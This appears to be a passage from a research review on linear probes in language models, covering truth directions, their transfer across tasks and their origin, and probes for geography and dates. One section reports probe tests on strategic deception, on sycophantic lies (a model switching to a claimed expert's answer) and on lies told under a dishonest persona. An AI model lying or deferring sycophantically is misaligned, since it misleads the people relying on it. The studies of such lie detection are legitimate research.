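The trend is clear, but an AUROC just above 0.5 is a weak standard for success. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong in the instruct version. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be due to the choice of layer rather than the model's ability.

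They also checked whether fitting a probe could by itself produce an apparent truth direction. On statements about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. Training the model had clearly added information to the activations that separated true statements from false ones, but this control cannot show whether that information was truth or a correlate of it.

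### Different tasks, different directions

Azizian and colleagues reached the most negative conclusion, but their probes predicted whether the model's own answer to a question was correct, rather than whether a statement written by the researchers was true. They used seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

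Probes transferred between similar sets of trivia questions but mostly failed elsewhere. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the directions for the two trivia sets that transferred best had one above 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found no cosine similarity above 0.31 between directions from three tasks in any of five small models, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

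"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's activations, rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates some shared structure. The cosine between two probes' weights can also differ greatly from the correlation between their scores, because activations vary far more along some axes than others. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with no correlation between them. The cosine is −0.8, but the correlation between the probes' scores is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, so they would classify most examples the same way.

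*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues, applies this correction to truth probes. The corrected cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. The high figure is partly expected, because the corrected cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' work are therefore weaker evidence than the failed transfer.

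The choice of layer does not explain that failure, since the results were similar at an earlier layer. The label probably matters more. When a model gives a wrong answer, it often cannot produce a better one, so a probe for correctness may have to rely on signs of uncertainty. Those signs could well differ between a sum and a question about biology. Yet Bao and colleagues found some transfer from simple statements to a model's own answers. A probe trained on the statements accepted about 80 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of the accepted answers, 64 per cent were correct, compared with about 20 per cent of those it rejected. This transfer involved factual recall, as did most of the transfer that Azizian and colleagues found.

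### When the model has not worked out the answer

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of statements while keeping the subject fixed. The easier statements said which country one or two cities were in, and the harder ones made claims about a list of five, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". Truth probes trained on single cities transferred to negations and to pairs joined by "and", but not to counting statements about the longer lists. Even a probe trained on the five-city lists reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and performance began to drop with lists of three. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

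Probes can transfer broadly when the statements are easy. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on the easier statements about cities. Equations and statements about cities share little vocabulary, so this is good evidence for a shared direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but it raised the transfer from single-operation equations to 1.0.

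The results on harder problems are evidence against a shared truth direction only if the model had worked out the answers. A model that failed to count the German cities, for example, has no truth value to represent. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether their models could judge the statements correctly, and the harder statements were also longer, so the experiments can't show whether the models lacked a shared direction or hadn't computed the answers.

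Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, describe a similar problem with changes in wording. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish, and used perplexity (how improbable the model finds a text) to measure how unfamiliar the altered statements were. Unlike the other teams, they retrained the probes on each altered version, so low scores could not be due to probes failing to transfer to new wording. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, the AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and declined with every method, including asking the model directly. The decline under direct questioning suggests that the model often failed to understand the altered text as well as to represent its truth.

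Negation was an exception, because Haller and colleagues' nonlinear probe did as well as before once they retrained it on negated statements. This supports the view that the information is present in the model and that the earlier probes had learned the wrong feature. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust to altered wording. That result is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that larger models handle negation better, because a model can treat "is" and "is not" consistently and still be sensitive to typos.

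### Lies and joint training

Ying and colleagues tested the widest range of statements, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of true and false claims (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others and to most existing tests of strategic deception, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lie.

One type was sycophantic lying. The model answered a science question, then saw it again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to an apparent expert may have changed its assessment, in which case its activations would contain no sign of a lie. Further training after the initial text prediction also seems to affect the probes' performance. Probes trained on four of the five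 types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

For the other, which they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expected false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A perfect detector of factual truth would score near 0. The result near 0.55 shows that the probes were not detecting honesty in this sense, but it does not show that the model no longer represented which statements were true.

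Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on every one, including both kinds of lie. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it. A probe trained on one domain could mix a general direction with a local one that is stronger there, so poor transfer does not rule out a general direction.

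A probe that succeeds after training on several domains does not prove that they share a truth direction. Suppose that the truth of statements about cities moves activations only along the first axis, and the truth of equations moves them only along the second. A probe trained on cities has the weights (1, 0) and does no better than chance on equations. A probe trained on both has the weights (1, 1) and classifies both perfectly, even though the two domains share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when training one probe on all seven of their tasks worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes.

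A better test is to leave one domain out of the joint training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance on the omitted task dropped substantially. Ying and colleagues' joint probe cannot be detecting factual truth alone, because it had to classify the same true statement as honest in an ordinary prompt and as a lie in the inverted one. Ying and colleagues could also train another successful probe after removing the first one's direction from the activations, and they extracted several perpendicular directions that each did well across the domains.

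Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. They tested whether Llama-8B used the directions by adding them to its activations while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions widened the gap in log probability between right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the factual questions suited the specific directions better. The case for a shared direction is therefore strongest for simple statements that the model can judge, where probes transfer without training on the new domain.

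### Why a truth direction could arise

Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tracking truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, if a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model should raise the probability that the text will also call the Earth flat.

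The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect, because the annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a meeting did not take place, the meeting would count as "false".

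To test whether this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, they trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In the rest both were random. So if the first attribute is wrong, the model should no longer favour the correct second one. When there are many possible attributes, distinguishing the two kinds of sequence lowers the model's loss on the last token by up to one bit if half the sequences are true, and by about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

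In a simplified version of the network, the layer turns "France" into "minus France, plus Paris" and "Paris" into "plus France, minus Paris". For the true pair "France, Paris", these cancel when added, leaving a short vector. For the false pair "France, Rome", the sum is "minus France, plus Italy, plus Paris, minus Rome", which is longer. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. This makes the other components larger in true sequences than in false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart. It also makes the model more confident in its next prediction when the first pair was true.

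The full one-layer model, in which training adjusted all the parameters, learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it memorised the pairs and predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to assign lower probability to the correct attribute in false sequences. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same phases.

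The pretrained model Llama-3-8B behaved partly as the hypothesis predicts. The correct completion of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise its probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that large models use the same circuit. In their experiments, the "true" attribute was also just the one that the training data usually paired with the subject. A direction that formed this way would put a common misconception on the true side if the training text repeated it often enough.

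## Whether space and time probes find a map or word associations

Probes for places and dates avoid some of the difficulties of probes for truth. The correct answers, such as the latitude of Rome, are undisputed, and because the probes predict numbers, we can measure how far off they are. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, argued from such probes that language models learn the basic ingredients of a world model. Critics have since obtained much of the same accuracy from word associations, and some of it from spelling alone.

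### Coordinates from names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names: three of places, at different scales, and three of people, works and news events. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, the songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020. The researchers ran each name through the Llama-2 models and took the activation at its last token. A ridge regression then predicted the latitude and longitude, or the date. These are the results for the 70B model, with the R² scores taken 60 per cent of the way through its layers:

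| Dataset | Names | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Error, group in training | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
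| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units, never scored more than 0.015 above the linear one, so a linear formula can extract nearly all the information about location and date that this network can extract from the activations. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

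### Adding up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a serious objection. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, all nearly perpendicular, and represents nothing about a place except its country. A probe could give the direction for France a weight of 46 and the direction for Japan a weight of 36, and predict a reasonable latitude for every French and Japanese place. The probe would then have learned the layout of the world from its training labels rather than from the model.

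To test whether the model represents only which country a place is in, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If the model represents only countries, the probe can't learn a weight for the missing one and should put all that country's places near the average of the training data. They measured the result by proximity error. For Rome, this is the share of places that the probe puts closer to Rome's true position than it puts Rome itself. Leaving the country out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the 0.5 expected from random predictions. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the average but at the wrong distance.

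Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features and the probe had memorised how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledged that features for membership in a broader group could produce the same result. A direction for "Mediterranean", learned from Spain and Greece, would shift predictions for Italian places in the right direction even if the probe had not been trained on any. Date predictions worsened less, with the error for historical figures rising only from 0.115 to 0.119 when a century was left out of training. But most of the omitted centuries have neighbours on both sides, so features that span several centuries could be enough to estimate the missing dates.

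They also looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values in prompts ending "was written in 19", the model's predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. This shows that the neuron can affect a predicted date, though they tested only three examples. When they switched the neuron off, the ten predictions that worsened most were mainly of words in titles, and only two were of digits in a year. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This changed the models' performance on next-word prediction and on a task that needs geographic information.

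### What word associations recover

Static word embeddings record only which words occur together. If a probe can also predict coordinates from them, a good score does not require anything the language model computes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found that static embeddings predicted city locations about as well as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with average errors of thousands of kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the earlier study's poor results to its small models, but did not test static embeddings on their own data.

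*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) probed word embeddings for the world places and historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same training and test split. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of embeddings. Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognise. Vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and vectors for western places were closer to the names of American universities.

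Averaging word vectors cannot distinguish between people or places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represent a whole article about one person or place. The scores below cover only names that have such a vector. The within-group columns give the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting each country's or century's average.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | Within country | R², year of death | Within century |
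|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² on places and Llama-2-7B on year of death. But Pythia locates a typical place more accurately, with a median error less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can offset better accuracy on the rest.

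Barenholtz argues that these scores mostly measure whether a probe puts each item in the right group. Predicting every place's position as the average for its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting when people died from the century alone would give an R² of almost 1. Word associations can support this kind of sorting well, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. A map should also order places within a country, but every representation did poorly at this.

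However, the within-country figures probably understate how much information Llama-2 contains about location within countries. Nearly all the variance in location lies between countries, so fitting differences within them does little to reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, Llama-2-7B's within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyse, covers a single country, so country membership cannot explain the R² of 0.799 that the probe on the 7B model reached there, although state membership could explain some of it.

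The same applies to dates. Within centuries, the new probe ordered the deaths of historical figures hardly better than before, with a correlation of 0.13. Yet the 7B model's probe had an R² of 0.788 on songs, films and books, which span only 70 years. Llama-2 may have a detailed timeline for recent popular culture and only a rough one for the distant past.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average position, including Llama-2-7B, which had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With whole periods left out, R² stayed slightly above zero for the two language models, at 0.11 and 0.19, and fell below zero for the static vectors.

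The comparison shows that fixed associations are enough for most of the published accuracy, but it cannot show that Llama-2 relies on word associations alone. Llama-2's remaining advantage could come from richer associations or from a different kind of structure, and Barenholtz does not claim to separate the two. The training of the entity vectors also favored them, because it identified each person and place and used Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7B.

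### How much the text gives away

Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a simpler baseline that knows nothing about which words occur together. It counts the runs of two to four characters in each name and predicts the location or date from those counts. Its score is a text-only floor, which a probe must beat to show that the model adds anything. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining headroom the probe recovers:

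share of headroom = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For world places the floor is 0.61 and the 70B model's score is 0.911, so the share is 0.301/0.39, or 77 per cent.

| Dataset | 7B score | 70B score | Text-only floor | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
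| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For New York, the 70B model's score lies within the floor's 95 per cent confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's lies below it. The 70B model's lead on this dataset could mean that large enough models form detailed maps of cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, but it could equally come from better use of borough names and numbers in the text. Newer models also seem to do poorly at this scale. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether models could supply a city's missing coordinate when given its name and the other coordinate. Their answers were within 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres of latitude, in 8.3 per cent of cases on average, and in 12.4 per cent for the best model. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization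 in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three open models could describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Before further training, two did worse than descriptions picked at random and the third did only slightly better.

Predictions from spelling alone score slightly higher than those from Barenholtz's averaged word vectors on both world places and historical figures. A score near 0.6 on these datasets therefore doesn't require a map or any knowledge of which words occur together. The entity vectors are a better test of word associations because they score well above spelling alone.

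Garg's shares are approximate. The formula assumes that a perfect score is possible, which can only make a positive share too small, but a better method of predicting from the text would raise the floor and reduce the share. The headroom above spelling also covers everything the model learned about a place in training, including word associations. With Barenholtz's entity vectors as the floor, the same formula gives Llama-2-7B about half the headroom for coordinates, (0.89 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) = 0.48 for latitude, but only a tenth for year of death. By this stricter standard, the evidence is much better for a map than for a timeline of historical figures.

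Garg applied the same method to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, using words as well as characters. The floor on the city statements was 0.46, about chance, so Marks and Tegmark's balancing of the countries seems to have worked. The floors on the two number datasets were 0.97 and 0.99, so a high probe score within either dataset is almost no evidence about the model.

The transfer results hold up in this test. A text-only classifier trained on the number statements scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while probes on the 13B and 70B models scored 0.97. The wording also helps explain one of the failures. When the text-only classifier was trained on *larger_than* and tested on *smaller_than*, it got every statement wrong, because the same cues now indicated the opposite answer. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, at 0.07, while the 70B model's probe scored 0.55.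 The 13B probe may therefore have learned little more than the wording.

### Why word statistics contain coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why static embeddings contain coordinates at all. They start from how often two words i and j occur near each other, P(i, j), compared with how often they would do so by chance. Their assumption is that, for words that name times or places, this depends only on the distance between them:

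P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j).

For example, 1850 and 1860 should occur together more often than chance, by about the same amount as 1920 and 1930. In a table of these values with one row and one column per year, each row repeats the one above it, shifted one step to the right. Static embeddings compress such a table into its strongest patterns, which are waves when the rows are shifted in this way. If the coordinate x runs from −1 to 1 and its ends join up, as they do for the months, the embedding consists of cos πx and sin πx, then cos 2πx and sin 2πx, and so on, with the slow waves usually the strongest.

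A linear probe can recover x by adding up the waves with suitable weights:

x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

With no noise, the first term alone gives an R² of 0.61, three terms give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. The slow waves give the rough position and the faster ones refine it. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's observation that their probes needed only a few principal components to get places and dates roughly in order, but many more to predict the actual values.

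Years and places do not form a loop, and US states are not evenly spaced, so the exact waves differ. Karkada and colleagues still found the predicted patterns for historical years and US states in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models. When they deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because "ski" still occurred more often with December and "beach" with August. The time of year affects the use of so many words that the circle does not depend on any small set of word pairs.

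In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the chronological order of US presidential speeches with little supervision and without fitting a probe. They took the difference between the embeddings of a few early texts and those of a few late ones, then projected other texts onto it.

Word associations and maps are therefore compatible, though the dispute presents them as alternatives. A table of the distances between cities is enough to draw a map of them, and co-occurrence counts work like a noisy version of that table because people write about nearby places together. Barenholtz's results show that a model could get most of its geographic information from word statistics, and Karkada and colleagues show how a map could form from those statistics. Ravfogel and colleagues explain truth directions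 similarly, starting from which statements tend to occur together.

The waves also make the failure on missing continents less surprising. A sum of waves can follow a straight line over one range and depart from it outside that range, just as sin x is close to x near zero but not farther out. A model could therefore have a good map of the world even if a linear probe trained without African cities fails to locate them. Leaving out a country surrounded by others is a fairer test, and Llama-2 did better on it.

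### Curves and directions

If embeddings consist of waves, the years lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions, and places lie on a curved sheet. This complicates the claim that a model represents time as a direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) looks for such curves with a method called the Manifold Probe. Instead of predicting only the year itself, as an ordinary probe does, it searches for smooth functions of the year that can be predicted linearly from the activations, then works out which directions the model uses for them.

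In Llama-2-7B, the function the probe predicted best for songs, films and books was very close to the year itself. The probe also found other functions, which after a rotation roughly picked out single decades. For US places, the best function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out single states. The same curved surface can therefore support both a coordinate and features for membership in a decade or state. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured a similar structure, a mesh of reference points at several scales in which each place is a combination of the nearest points. On this view, finding directions for countries or decades would not be evidence against a map or a timeline.

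A linear probe can decode a variable perfectly even if the model stores it along a curve. Suppose the model represents a date z, scaled to run from −1 to 1, as the point (z, z²). Projecting onto (1, 0) gives z exactly, so the date is perfectly decodable along one direction. But changing the date from z = 0 to z = 1 means moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the starting point instead gives (1, 0), which doesn't represent any date. No single direction changes the date correctly everywhere on the curve. The representation is therefore linear under a definition that requires only that a linear formula can predict the variable, but not under a stricter one that requires the model to store the variable along a line.

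Modell's steering experiment accounted for the curve by using a different vector for each target year. He added these vectors to the activation at the end of a work's title and measured how often the model then gave a release date within two years of the target. The interventions partly succeeded. They worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. They rarely stopped the model from giving a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s. This is better evidence that the model uses its representation of time than the single-neuron experiment, because it covers 1,400 works and targets from 1950 to 2020. However, both experiments only asked the model to recall a date, so a model that stored each date separately could pass them without having a timeline. A timeline should also affect judgements about order, such as which of two songs came out first.
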